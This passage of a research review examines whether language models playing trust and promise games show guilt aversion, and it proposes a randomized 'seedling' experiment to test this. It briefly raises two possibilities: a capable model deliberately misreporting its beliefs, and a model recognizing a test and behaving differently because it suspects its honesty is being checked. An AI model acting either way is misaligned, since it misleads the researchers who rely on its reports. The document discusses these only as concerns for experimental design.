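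Contributions can stay steady even when players respond to each other's past moves. Suppose each player contributes 4 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average contribution in the last round. If everyone starts at 10 tokens, everyone will keep contributing 10, since 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10. Groups of identical players may have nothing to adjust to. Scripted partners who gradually cut their contributions would better test whether players respond.

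The evidence on how the end of the game affects contributions is stronger. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after each round than when it was fixed at ten rounds. But when the prompt announced the final round, the model kept contributing its usual amount at all but one temperature.

### From small models to larger ones

Teo's models treated the last round like any other, but larger models don't seem to. Although GPT-4 also did so in Akata and colleagues' experiments, Teo notes that more capable models in a recent benchmark defect in the last round. Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family as Teo's models, kept its tokens in one of Madmoun and Lahlou's games because no rounds remained. However, Madmoun and Lahlou's prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and Teo's did not, so size may not be the only cause of the difference.

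*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by several of the researchers behind *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, also reports a drift towards defection near the end of games. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, and sorted their play into four standard strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. These labels describe how a model plays but not why. A guilt-averse player who takes the partner's last move as a sign of what the partner expects could make exactly the same moves as a tit-for-tat player.

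The extreme alternation of Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite may be peculiar to a few models. Gemma and Falcon are about the same size but switched far less, and GPT-4 had the opposite problem of sticking too rigidly to one action. Messages can't do much to steady a model whose play is already steady, so the fall from 63.8 to 18.9 percent is a poor guide to their effect on a larger model. The finding that messages help players coordinate has broader support, because it holds for both the small models and models with 70 billion parameters or more.

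It's much less clear whether larger models respond to a message's content, its apparent source or the mere presence of text. Four models of similar size differed on this, and Lorè and colleagues tested no larger ones. The evidence on adapting to partners comes from newer models, but Huynh, Pham and colleagues chose models that companies might deploy in large numbers, and used versions of Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 that don't reason before answering.

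## Whether a model's reported beliefs guide its choices

A model trustee is guilt-averse only if it has a second-order belief, meaning an estimate of what the trustor expects, and this belief affects its choice. Messages and past moves change what models do, but few experiments have checked whether they do so by changing this belief. Checking this requires measuring the belief, which researchers can do by asking the model, inferring the belief from its choices, or looking for it in the model's internal activity.

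### Asking, inferring and looking inside

The easiest way to find out what a model believes is to ask it. Charness and Dufwenberg could pay their human trustees for accurate answers, but nobody can credibly do that with a model, and its answer may have no connection to anything else it does.

An experimenter can infer a model's belief instead of asking for it directly. Yan and colleagues, for example, inferred what models assume about trustees from long chains of forecasts. But a trustee's choice depends on his guilt sensitivity, γ, as well as his belief, b. In the promise game, a guilt-averse trustee cooperates when b is above 0.4/γ, so if he cooperates, b must be above 0.2 if γ is 2, but above 0.8 if γ is 0.5. An experimenter who doesn't know γ therefore learns little about b from one choice. Using a belief inferred from a choice to explain that same choice would also be circular.

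The third method uses a probe, a simple formula that predicts a fact, such as how often the opponent picks each option, from a model's activations. Researchers fit the formula to activations recorded during many games in which they know the fact, then test it on new games. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. Probes also require access to activations, which companies don't provide for closed models such as GPT-5.

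### Two tests of a reported belief

Asking a model what it believes is the only one of these methods that is both simple and available for every model, so it would help to know when to rely on the answers. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) devised two tests for this and tried them on medical diagnosis. A model read a patient's details and reported the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, it read the same details and chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

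The sufficiency test checks whether the report contains all the information about the patient's condition that the choice reveals. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients but diagnoses the disease in only some of them. If the diagnosed patients have it more often than the rest, the model's choice drew on information that its report left out. Formally, among patients with the same reported probability p, the choice a should carry no further information about the true condition θ.

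The monotonicity test checks whether choices shift consistently as p, the reported probability that the patient has the condition, changes. With two options, the rate of choosing a given option must either never fall or never rise as p rises. With three or more, choices must shift toward the options that are relatively more valuable if the patient has the condition.

Neither test requires assumptions about the model's preferences, which is useful when nobody knows whether the payoffs in a prompt matter to it. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a model passes both tests, its choices could have come from a decision-maker who held the reported beliefs and chose rationally, apart from some randomness. The beliefs don't have to be accurate, since a decision-maker can act rationally on a mistaken estimate.

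Yamin and colleagues asked for the belief and the choice in separate conversations because stating a belief can change what people do next. It can also change what models do. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 began to take turns once they asked it to predict its partner's move. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) reports that asking models "What do the other players think YOU will do?" mostly worsened their play in auctions and matching tasks. The share of their written plans that discussed opponents rose from 28 to 51 percent. That experiment prompted second-order beliefs but didn't measure them. If the model is asked for its choice first, it can report a belief that justifies what it has just done.

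Separate conversations have a drawback too, because a model may work out what its partner expects when asked, but not think about it when only choosing a move. Its answer then shows what it can infer, and researchers need the two tests to see whether its choices reflect the same information.

### Results from medical diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout on 200 cases each of heart disease, diabetes, fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much information the reports left out, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the reported probability alone and then from the probability and the choice together. Adding the choice reduced the average squared error by the following amounts:

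| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. On average they are, but in the heart disease task even DeepSeek-R1's reports left out a good deal. Reports that are reliable in one task may be unreliable in another, so the results don't show that reports about a partner's expectations would be reliable.

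Models did better on the monotonicity test. Choices shifted clearly and consistently with the reported probability in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama-4 Scout's choices in the fever task clearly violated monotonicity. In the other six, choices may not have changed over part of the probability range.

Llama-4 Scout's reports were also less stable. Its answers changed much more when the researchers told it they would score its probabilities for accuracy than they did between repeated runs of the ordinary prompt. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the two changes were about the same size.

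The beliefs in this study concerned a patient's illness. No other player was involved, so they were neither first-order nor second-order beliefs.

### Applying the tests to a trustee

The same tests can also be used for second-order beliefs if the trustor's expectation replaces the patient's condition. Suppose the trustor is counting on the full $10 in some promise games and expects nothing in others. The trustee reads messages with clues about which is true. It reports the probability that she is counting on cooperation in one conversation and makes its choice in another. The guilt formula still applies, with that probability as b.

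The table gives invented cooperation rates for two trustees. Assume both trustees' reports are accurate on average, so that when a trustee reports 20 percent, the trustor expects cooperation in 20 percent of games.

| Reported probability | Trustee A, she expects nothing | Trustee A, she is counting on it | Trustee B, she expects nothing | Trustee B, she is counting on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
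| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% | 70% | 30% | 60% |

Trustee A passes both tests. Its cooperation rises with the reported probability, and at each level the trustor's actual expectation makes no further difference. Trustee B fails both. At every level, it cooperates 30 percentage points more often when the trustor expects it to, so its choices depend on her expectation in a way its reports don't capture. As the reported probability goes up, its overall cooperation rate also rises from 46 to 65 percent and then falls to 54 percent.

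Trustee B may still be guilt-averse. It may respond to signs of the trustor's hopes but not mention them when asked, which would mean its reports are inaccurate. Or it may keep promises for their own sake. If it promised more often in games where the trustor was counting on cooperation, its promises alone could produce the 30-point gap. The tests assume that a decision-maker cares about the choice and the unknown fact, but not separately about other details of the case, such as a promise. An experimenter should therefore compare games in which the trustee made the same promise.

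Passing both tests isn't enough to show guilt aversion, which also requires cooperation to rise with the reported belief. The monotonicity test allows movement in either direction, so Trustee A would still pass if its rates fell from 70 percent to 30. A trustee who repays kindness could behave that way. A trustee who always cooperates passes the sufficiency test automatically because its choice never varies.

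### Whether the belief or the choice comes first

Even Trustee A's pattern doesn't show that its beliefs caused its choices. The consensus effect may make its reported beliefs follow its intentions, and it could still pass both tests. Or a word such as "share" in a message could raise both the cooperation rate and the reported probability without either affecting the other. Separate conversations prevent the model from reading its own choice before reporting a belief, but it may still form the same inclination in both. Yamin and colleagues add that a capable model could pass while deliberately misreporting what it believes.

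Changing a model's belief and seeing whether its choice changes provides better evidence. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) first measured how well models' reported beliefs matched their behavior in the trust game, then put beliefs into the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B played trustors with $10 to send. The researchers asked each model how traits such as age or openness affect trust or the amount people send, then had it play 50 personas with different traits.

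They compared the model's ranking of the groups with the actual order of its personas' average transfers. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. With the game explained and dollar amounts requested, the median correlation across nine traits was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and 0 for the smaller one. These medians are rough because some traits had very few categories. US citizenship has only two, so its correlation can only be 1 or −1, and a model that guessed would match perfectly half the time.

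The dollar estimates also exaggerated how much the traits mattered. The models' predictions of how much of the variation in transfers openness would explain were off by 54 to 56 percentage points. Explaining the game before asking how traits affect trust did not improve the match overall.

Mannekote and colleagues then added beliefs about trust to the persona prompts. These were either the model's own earlier answers or altered versions of them, and the table gives the correlation between the beliefs in the prompt and what the model did:

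| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (compared with earlier answers) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The Llama models became more consistent when they were shown their own reported beliefs, but Gemma was no longer consistent. Altering the beliefs mostly had little effect on the models' choices, which should have changed too if the beliefs had guided them. So an experimenter can't assume that a model has adopted a belief just because the prompt states it.

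The models were also poor at predicting their own transfers. They played against trustees who returned a fixed $1, $3 or $5, and forecast what they would send up to six rounds ahead. In most cases, the error grew the further ahead they forecast.

All of these beliefs were about how a persona, or the model playing it, would act as a trustor, so they weren't even first-order beliefs about the other player. The models are old and don't reason before they answer. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might be more consistent.

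### Beliefs inside the model and in the prompt

Models may hold more information about their opponents than they report. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in simple repeated games, a form of poker and a party game about a secret word. In the repeated games, the models chose A or B against an opponent who picked each option with a fixed probability, and the probes tested for a first-order belief about what the opponent would do. In the other games, the hidden facts were private cards, secret words and identities. Probes usually recovered the hidden facts more accurately than the models did when asked.

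The comparison favors the probes because researchers fitted each one to the correct answers from many games, while the models answered without such training. Sobotka and colleagues checked whether a probe was computing the answer itself, rather than reading it from the model, by fitting a similar formula directly to the information in the prompt. For most of the hidden facts, this formula did much worse than the probe. But for the opponent's probabilities, it did nearly as well, because counting past moves gives a good estimate. This probe may therefore have recovered a record of those moves rather than a belief the model had formed.

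The study's most striking result depends on the same probabilities. A player who always chose the best reply to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model in about 95 percent of games. That percentage exaggerates the gap, since a model that chose the better option 99 times out of 100 would still earn slightly less. But the average gap was also large, with Llama earning only 34 percent of the possible improvement over random play. The conclusion held when the researchers had each model always take its most likely action. So the models had useful information and used it poorly, whether or not that information counts as a belief.

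One reason was that the models preferred the letter A. When A was the best reply, they often gave it a probability above 90 percent, but they were much less likely to choose B when B was best. When the researchers swapped the labels, the models still favored the option labeled A. In a trust game, a preference like this could hide a response to the partner's expectation or be mistaken for one.

Sobotka and colleagues also changed the internal beliefs directly by adding the probe's direction to the activations, much as Lorè and colleagues removed a direction related to messages. In about 70 percent of trials in the repeated games, this moved the models' play toward what they would have done against the corresponding opponent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. In poker, the intervention on gpt-oss did no better than chance. The effect in the repeated games is evidence that something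 along that direction influences choices, though only weakly.

Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices much more, but it didn't consistently improve their payoffs. A large response to a stated belief therefore doesn't show that a model is using it well. An experimenter who tells a model trustee what the trustor expects also has to check that the model's choices fit the content of the statement.

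Newer models may be better at acting on their beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini showed little gap between its beliefs and its choices in games with two options, but the gap returned in games with three.

### Following a belief through the reasoning

A reasoning model writes a long text before choosing, so researchers can check whether its belief settles before its choice. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, ran this check on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B in 250 prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds each. The opponent always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, copied the model's last move, or cooperated until the model first defected and always defected after that. After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and measured the probabilities the model gave to each type of opponent and to each move. The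 probabilities for opponent types were first-order beliefs about how the opponent plays.

The belief usually settled before the choice. It reached its final value at a median of 29 percent of the way through the reasoning against an opponent who always defected, and 88 percent against one who copied the last move. The choice settled at about 98 percent. For every opponent, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the choice better than changes in the choice predicted later changes in the belief, but the two standardized coefficients differed by only 0.03 to 0.17.

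The prompt may have encouraged this order by instructing the model to think about "what your opponent is likely to do" and then about which action would serve its interests. A model that followed these instructions would discuss the opponent first even if it already leaned toward a move. A third factor could also change the model's view of the opponent and its preferred move at different speeds. For example, a sentence about an earlier defection might change the view immediately and the preferred move a few sentences later.

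Tirapongprasert and colleagues tested which parts of the reasoning mattered by removing sentences one at a time and measuring how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. In one game, removing a sentence noting the opponent's steady cooperation changed its predictions for later sentences in which it settled on the opponent's type. This is stronger evidence than timing, but removing a sentence removes its wording along with the belief it expresses. The researchers say the model's internal representations guide its decisions but are not their only cause.

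Correct beliefs and good choices didn't always go together. After reasoning about a random opponent, the model identified the opponent as random in only 26 percent of rounds but gave the best move an average probability of 87 percent, because it tended to defect when it was unsure. Against an opponent that copied the model's last move, reasoning hardly improved identification and lowered the probability the model gave the best move from 71 to 35 percent. In nearly 95 percent of the rounds where the model ended up wrong about this opponent, it had reached the right answer earlier and abandoned it.

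### Beliefs about what the opponent expects

Among these studies, only *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured a second-order belief. The models played repeated hide-and-seek with two options. The seeker wins a point if both players choose the same option, and the hider wins one if they choose differently. The opponents were programs that learned from play, and some of them formed expectations about what the model would do next. The researchers could read these expectations from the programs and check the model's reports against them.

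GPT-5.4 was poor at estimating what its opponent expected when it had only the record of past moves. Over 216 decisions, its reported estimates were typically off by about 16 percentage points, whereas answering "50 percent" every time would have been off by about 11. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's expectation also didn't reliably improve its predictions of the opponent's next move.

Training on good moves improved Qwen2.5-7B's play against the opponent used in training, but the model's reports of what opponents expected remained less accurate than guessing the same value every time. Good play is therefore poor evidence that a model has accurate beliefs about what the other player expects.

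GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions when it relied on its own reports, and in 52 of 54 when the researchers told it what the opponent expected. The researchers also gave it shuffled expectations, which had the same form but didn't match the situation. With a win worth 1 point and a loss worth −1, the correct expectations improved its expected result by about 0.3 points per round compared with the shuffled ones. GPT-5.4 was therefore responding to the specific values, not just to the presence of a number.

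It could have done so with a simple rule. If the seeker expects the hider to choose option 1, he will probably choose option 1 himself, so the hider should choose option 2. Applying this rule doesn't require tracking how the seeker's expectations change. Trust games may also make the other player's expectation easier to learn, since a trustor can state it. But if she doesn't, a model might ignore her expectation because it failed to work out what she expects.

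In hide-and-seek, a player also has a selfish reason to care what the opponent expects, because those expectations help predict the opponent's move. The trustee in the promise game has no such reason, since the trustor has already moved. GPT-5.4's success when told what its opponent expected shows that it can use a second-order belief to win, but not that it would give up money because of such a belief.

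## An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

With a language model as the trustee, one experiment can randomly vary both the promise and the trustor's expectation. The experiment proposed here is built from published designs, but nobody appears to have run it. Estimates are unreliable unless both are randomized. Ederer and Stremitzer calculated that expectations explained almost twice as much of the variation in trustees' payments as promises did, but they urged skepticism about this figure because they had not assigned the promises.

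### The game under a new story

The model plays the trustee in the promise game, which the prompt presents as a story about two growers. The trustor has a tray of seedlings. If she keeps it, each grower earns 5 credits. If she gives it to the model, the model can raise the seedlings until autumn, which earns each grower 10, or sell them at once, which earns the model 14 and the trustor nothing. Raising them is cooperating and selling them is defecting, but the prompt uses neither word.

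The new story makes it harder for the model to repeat a remembered result. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, proposes a further precaution, which is to search public training data for a game's payoffs and names before testing any model. The payoffs 5, 10 and 14 might well fail that check, since economists have used them for 20 years. Multiplying them by seven gives 35, 70 and 98 and leaves the guilt threshold where it was. (The examples below keep the original numbers because they are easier to follow.)

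The prompt states the payoffs but doesn't tell the model to maximize them or give it a role like the "profit-maximizing" assistant of Li and colleagues. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) instead recommend describing payments as experimenters do for people, so that the results are comparable. They also suspect that models would behave much the same without these hypothetical payments.

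When the model isn't instructed to earn credits, the experimenter needs evidence that it prefers more credits to fewer. The model therefore first makes the same choice between 10 and 14 credits without a partner. If it doesn't reliably take the 14, it may give up nothing it values by cooperating in the main game, and its choices there can't be used to estimate γ, its guilt sensitivity.

A coin flip determines whether the model gets the tray. If the trustor chose to hand it over, a 10 percent expectation would be hard to believe. The coin flip also means that she has done the model no favor, so a wish to repay kindness can't offset guilt aversion. The drawback is that the trustor no longer decides whether to trust the model. A further set of runs could let her decide, using only the 50 and 90 percent expectations, to see whether the results carry over.

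The trustor states her expectation after she learns the result of the coin toss, because the guilt formula uses what she expects once the tray has gone to the model. If she is 90 percent sure of cooperation, she expects 9 credits at that point. Before the toss she expects only 7, the average of 9 and 5.

### Setting the expectation

Each trustor guesses the chance that her partner will cooperate, and the experimenter randomly pairs each run of the model with a trustor who guessed 10, 50 or 90 percent. The trustors can be people or other models. To produce guesses this far apart, the experimenter varies what trustors know about the price of an early sale. Each trustor knows only that an early sale would earn her partner 8 credits in a certain share of pairs and more than 10 in the rest. At 8 credits, even a selfish partner would raise the seedlings, so increasing this share from 10 to 50 to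 90 percent should raise her guess. The trustee knows that its own price is 14 credits.

This works without deception as long as the experimenter really runs pairs with both kinds of price. It adapts an idea from *Testing guilt aversion with an exogenous shift in beliefs* (Khalmetski, 2016). In that paper's game, the sender knew what he would gain by lying, while the receiver knew only the distribution of such gains. Changing that distribution changed what the receiver could expect without changing the sender's own gain.

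The trustor must not know that her partner will see her guess, or she might exaggerate it. Ellingsen and colleagues kept this from their trustors, paid them for accurate guesses, and told the players who saw a guess that the trustor didn't know it would be passed on. The model should receive the same explanation, so that it has no reason to read the guess as an appeal.

Disclosing a partner's expectation may still affect behavior by itself. In *A note on testing guilt aversion*, Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens compared disclosure with asking players what they thought their partners expected, and with having players choose separately for each of several possible expectations. The last two methods gave similar results, but players who were shown a low expectation were significantly kinder than either method would suggest. Such kindness would weaken the measured response to expectations and hide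 guilt aversion.

A model can also make each choice in a fresh conversation, so it responds to one expectation without seeing the others.

### Who promised, and whether the promise arrived

Before the coin toss, the trustor may receive a message. There are five versions:

- The model wrote a promise to raise the seedlings, and it arrived.
- The model wrote the promise, but it got lost.
- Another agent wrote the promise, it arrived, and the model then took over that agent's greenhouse.
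- Another agent wrote the promise, it got lost, and the model then took over.
- The model wrote a message of similar length about the weather, with no promise.

The version with another agent is based on Vanberg's experiment, which switched partners, and the lost message is based on Ismayilov and Potters. In Ismayilov and Potters's experiment, losing the promise could also change what the trustor expected. Here the disclosed guess (10, 50 or 90 percent) stays the same whether or not the message arrived, so any effect of delivery must come from something other than a change in that guess.

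The promises should be in the model's own words. Ederer and Stremitzer mention an earlier experiment in which people could send only ready-made promises, which had little effect. The experimenter can let the model write freely, keep the conversations in which it promised, and continue copies of each under every combination of the other conditions. In the versions with another agent, the same words appear under that agent's name. If the model reasons privately before writing, the experimenter should delete that reasoning so that the later choice can't simply follow an earlier plan.

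The version without a promise is harder to match. If the experimenter uses only conversations in which the model chose not to promise, those conversations may also differ from the others in other ways. Replacing the promise with a sentence about the weather solves this, but the model then reads a message it didn't write. The assigned messages in Shi and colleagues' announcement games have the same drawback. Running the comparison both ways would show whether this drawback matters.

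### How the model learns what the trustor expects

The model learns the trustor's expectation in one of three ways. It may read a number, in the statement that she "put the chance at 90 percent". It may read a description without a number, either that she has already arranged to spend her share in the autumn or that she has written the seedlings off. Or it may read only what she knew about prices and have to work out what she would expect.

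The numbers in the price information could themselves influence the model, so half of the prompts should state how often an early sale brings 8 credits, and the other half how often it brings more than 10. A high expectation then goes with a high number in one half and a low number in the other. The experimenter should also ask the model, in a separate conversation, what the trustor expects. If the model can't work this out, its failure to respond to implied expectations is not evidence for or against guilt.

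A fourth form is a placebo message. The model reads that the trustor guessed a wheel numbered from 1 to 100 would stop at 90. The message contains the same number and a guess by the same person, but no information about what she expects from the model. Ellingsen and colleagues used a similar control, in which players saw their partner's guess about a randomly drawn amount of money, and found no sign that the number influenced them. A remark about a wheel is also less odd than the sentences about grass and squares that Lorè and colleagues attributed to a partner.

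The wheel message doesn't rule out that the model is reacting to the combination of "90 percent" and "raise the seedlings". To test for this, the experimenter can include two guesses in the prompt, one by the model's partner and one by a trustor in another pair. In half of the runs the partner guesses 90 and the other trustor guesses 10, and in the other half they swap guesses. The experimenter also varies which guess comes first. Both prompts contain the same words and numbers, so only a model that tracks who made which guess can respond consistently to its partner's guess.

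### Expectations and instructions

Companies train language models to do what people ask. A model may therefore read "she expects you to raise the seedlings" as a polite order, and a 90 percent expectation as a firmer order than a 10 percent one. It would then cooperate more as the expectation rose, which is also what guilt aversion predicts. Telling the model that the trustor doesn't know it will see her guess makes this reading less likely but can't rule it out.

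Changing the payoffs would separate guilt aversion from the other explanations. Suppose the trustor earns 10 whichever option the model chooses, while the model still gets 10 for raising the seedlings and 14 for selling them. She has guessed that it will raise them but loses nothing if it doesn't. A guilt-averse trustee would sell them whatever her guess. A trustee that treats the guess as an order, or one that tries to make people's predictions come true, would raise them more often when the guess is 90 percent than when it is lower. A trustee that keeps promises for their own sake would raise them if it had promised to, whatever the guess.

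The prompt can also include a request from the trustor, "Please raise them," in half of the runs. If this sentence increases cooperation by the same amount whether the expectation is 10, 50 or 90 percent, the model responds to requests, and any remaining difference in cooperation between the three expectations needs another explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the cooperation rate should change in nine comparisons. The column for other norms uses the rule "split evenly". The column for transcript conditioning assumes a model that cooperates more after reading a higher percentage. The last column is for a trustee that cares about expectations only if its own promise created them, as Ederer and Stremitzer propose for people.

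| Change | Guilt aversion | Promise-keeping for its own sake | Other norms | Transcript conditioning | Expectations count only after own promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated expectation rises from 10 to 90 percent, own promise arrived | Rises | No change | No change | Rises | Rises |
| Same rise, no promise | Rises | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| Same rise, only implied, own promise arrived | Rises | No change | No change | No consistent change | Rises |
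| Placebo number rises from 10 to 90 | No change | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| Stated expectation rises, but trustor gets 10 either way | No change | No change | No change | Rises | No change |
| Own promise instead of another agent's, expectation at 90 percent | No change | Rises | No change | No change | Rises |
| Own promise arrives instead of getting lost, expectation at 90 percent | No change | No change, if an unread promise binds | No change | No change | Rises |
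| Trustor's payoffs double, expectation at 50 percent, own promise arrived | Rises | No change | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Defector's payoff rises from 14 to 16, own promise arrived | Threshold rises by half | May fall, equally at every expectation | No change | No change | Threshold rises by half |

The doubled payoffs come from Stringhi, who changed only the trustor's side of the game. Here the trustor would earn 20 instead of 10 if the model cooperates. At γ = 0.8, a guilt-averse trustee's threshold for cooperating falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because each point of probability now stands for twice as much money. For a trustee that wants equal shares, cooperating becomes less attractive because it leaves the trustor 10 credits ahead. In Stringhi's experiment, trustees' average second-order belief fell from 0.35 to 0.20 when the stakes doubled. Disclosing a guess of 50 percent in both versions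 prevents such a fall here.

A combination of motives can also produce the pattern in the last column. Suppose a trustee has a guilt sensitivity of 0.35 and also treats breaking its own promise as a loss of 2 credits. After a promise, defecting is worth 12 − 3.5b credits to the trustee, where b is the probability the trustor assigns to cooperation. That is 8.85 credits when b is 0.9 and 10.25 when b is 0.5, so the trustee cooperates only in the first case. Without a promise, defecting is worth at least 10.5 credits, so the trustee never cooperates. Expectations therefore appear to matter only after a promise, even though the trustee's guilt sensitivity is the same without one.

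Lowering the price of an early sale to 12 credits reveals the difference. Without a promise, and at an expectation of 90 percent, defecting is then worth 8.85 to this trustee, so it cooperates. A trustee that considers expectations only after making a promise still defects.

### Predicting the threshold at a new payoff

An experimenter can test whether a model weighs the trustor's disappointment against its own gain or just follows the percentage by estimating γ at one payoff and using it to predict choices at another. If the model weighs the two, its threshold should rise by half, from 0.4/γ when defecting pays 14 to 0.6/γ when it pays 16.

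Since a model's choices vary from run to run, the experimenter needs a formula for rates. A common choice is

probability of cooperating = 1 / (1 + e^(−λx)), with x = 10γb − (D − 10)

Here D is the defector's payoff, b is the probability the trustor assigns to cooperation, and x is how many more credits cooperating is worth than defecting under the guilt formula. The number λ measures how consistently the model picks the better option. At x = 0, the model cooperates half the time.

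This test should be run without promises, so that a dislike of breaking them can't interfere, and with two extra levels of expectation, 30 and 70 percent. The table contains invented data for three models, A, B and C, which behave identically at a payoff of 14:

| Trustor's expectation | All three at 14 | Predicted at 16 | A at 16 | B at 16 | C at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 3% |
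| 30% | 31% | 14% | 13% | 32% | 6% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 28% | 49% | 12% |
| 70% | 69% | 45% | 44% | 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 83% | 65% | 66% | 82% | 40% |

At a payoff of 14, cooperation reaches 50 percent when the expectation is 0.5, so γ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The steepness of the rise gives λ = 0.5. At an expectation of 0.9, for example, x = 7.2 − 4 = 3.2, and the formula gives a cooperation rate of 83 percent. If the payoff is 16 and the expectation is still 0.9, x falls to 1.2 and the predicted rate falls to 65 percent. The expectation at which cooperation reaches 50 percent should rise to 0.75. These predictions use no data from the higher payoff.

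Model A fits the predictions. Model B responds to the percentage but not to the temptation, so it isn't weighing one against the other. Model C reacts more strongly than predicted. A guilt sensitivity of only 0.4 plus a fixed reason to cooperate worth 2 credits would produce exactly this pattern, with the same threshold as Model A at a payoff of 14 but a threshold of 1 at 16.

Guilt sensitivity that falls as the stakes rise could also explain C. *Heterogeneous guilt sensitivities and incentive effects* (Bellemare, Sebald and Suetens, 2017) reports an experiment in which guilt sensitivity depended on the size of the stakes for 60 percent of decision-makers, and for them it fell on average as the stakes rose. If a model's γ also fell as the payoff rose from 14 to 16, its threshold would rise by more than half. Testing a payoff of 12 would help separate the two explanations. If C had a fixed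 reason to cooperate worth 2 credits, it would cooperate about 60 percent of the time at that payoff, even at an expectation of 10 percent. A model with γ at 0.8 would do so about 35 percent of the time, and a slightly higher γ at the lower stakes would hardly change that.

The trustor must not learn that the payoff has changed, or she would expect less and the trustee would know it. The uncertainty about prices prevents her from learning this. The estimate of γ should also use the disclosed expectations, not the model's reports about them. *Measuring the willingness to pay to avoid guilt* (Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel, 2010) found that using people's stated beliefs made them seem willing to pay about twice as much to avoid guilt, unless the analysis allowed for the link between beliefs and preferences.

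### How many plays, and how many wordings

Suppose the experimenter wants to detect a rise in cooperation from 50 to 60 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of finding the difference if it exists, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. The number of plays needed in each of the two conditions is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so about 390 plays per cell is enough. With three expectations, five versions of the promise and four forms of information, the experiment has 60 cells and needs 23,400 plays. Each play is a single choice, so this is less work than the 19,200 ten-round games that Lorè and colleagues ran.

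Testing whether expectations matter more after a promise than without one requires more plays, because the experimenter has to compare two differences. Detecting a ten-point gap between them takes about 780 plays in each of four cells. An effect of five points, similar in size to the one Ederer and Stremitzer found in people's payments, takes about 1,560 plays per cell. The experimenter should also choose the main comparisons in advance and correct for the number of them. With nine independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37 percent.

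These figures assume that every play is independent, but repeated answers to one prompt are not independent evidence about how the model behaves in general. The clearest case in Wang and colleagues' results is GPT-4o, which set its lowest acceptable ultimatum offer at $1 in all 100 runs. Another thousand runs would have made that figure more certain for that prompt, but would not have shown how the model answers a differently worded one.

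If cooperation averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points between wordings, and each wording is played m times, the effective number of independent plays falls to the total divided by 1 + 0.04(m − 1). The 0.04 is the variance between wordings (0.1²) divided by the total variance (0.5 × 0.5).

| Wordings | Plays of each | Total plays | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
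| 1 | 390 | 390 | 24 |
| 5 | 78 | 390 | 96 |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 441 |

Teo suggests at least five paraphrases of each game, which would be far too few under this assumption. Using the same 60 wordings in every cell also helps, because a wording that makes the model more cooperative in general then affects both sides of a comparison. It doesn't help if the treatment's effect depends on the wording, which is a realistic worry because the effect of messages in Lorè and colleagues' games reversed in a few settings. The experimenter should therefore resample whole wordings when calculating margins of error, much as Lorè and colleagues resampled whole games rather than single moves.

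### What could go wrong

The model may recognize the test despite the seedlings. It could then repeat the answer it remembers from published experiments, or cooperate because it suspects someone is checking its honesty. Asking it in a separate conversation what the experiment is for would show how often it can guess the purpose, but not whether the guess affected its choices. Discarding every run whose reasoning mentions a test could leave an unrepresentative set. Relying on predictions the model could not have taken from published results, such as the threshold at a payoff of 16, is therefore safer.

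The answer format can matter as much as the story. Since the order and the letters of the options can change cooperation rates, the experimenter should vary both. Wang and colleagues also compared open answers with lists of options for four models and five decisions, and the format made a significant difference in 11 of the 20 cases. They recommend open answers where possible. In the seedling game, the model can say in a sentence what it will do, and a program can classify the answer. The experimenter should report how many answers were unusable in each condition, because a model that refuses to answer mainly when it would otherwise defect will look more cooperative than it is.

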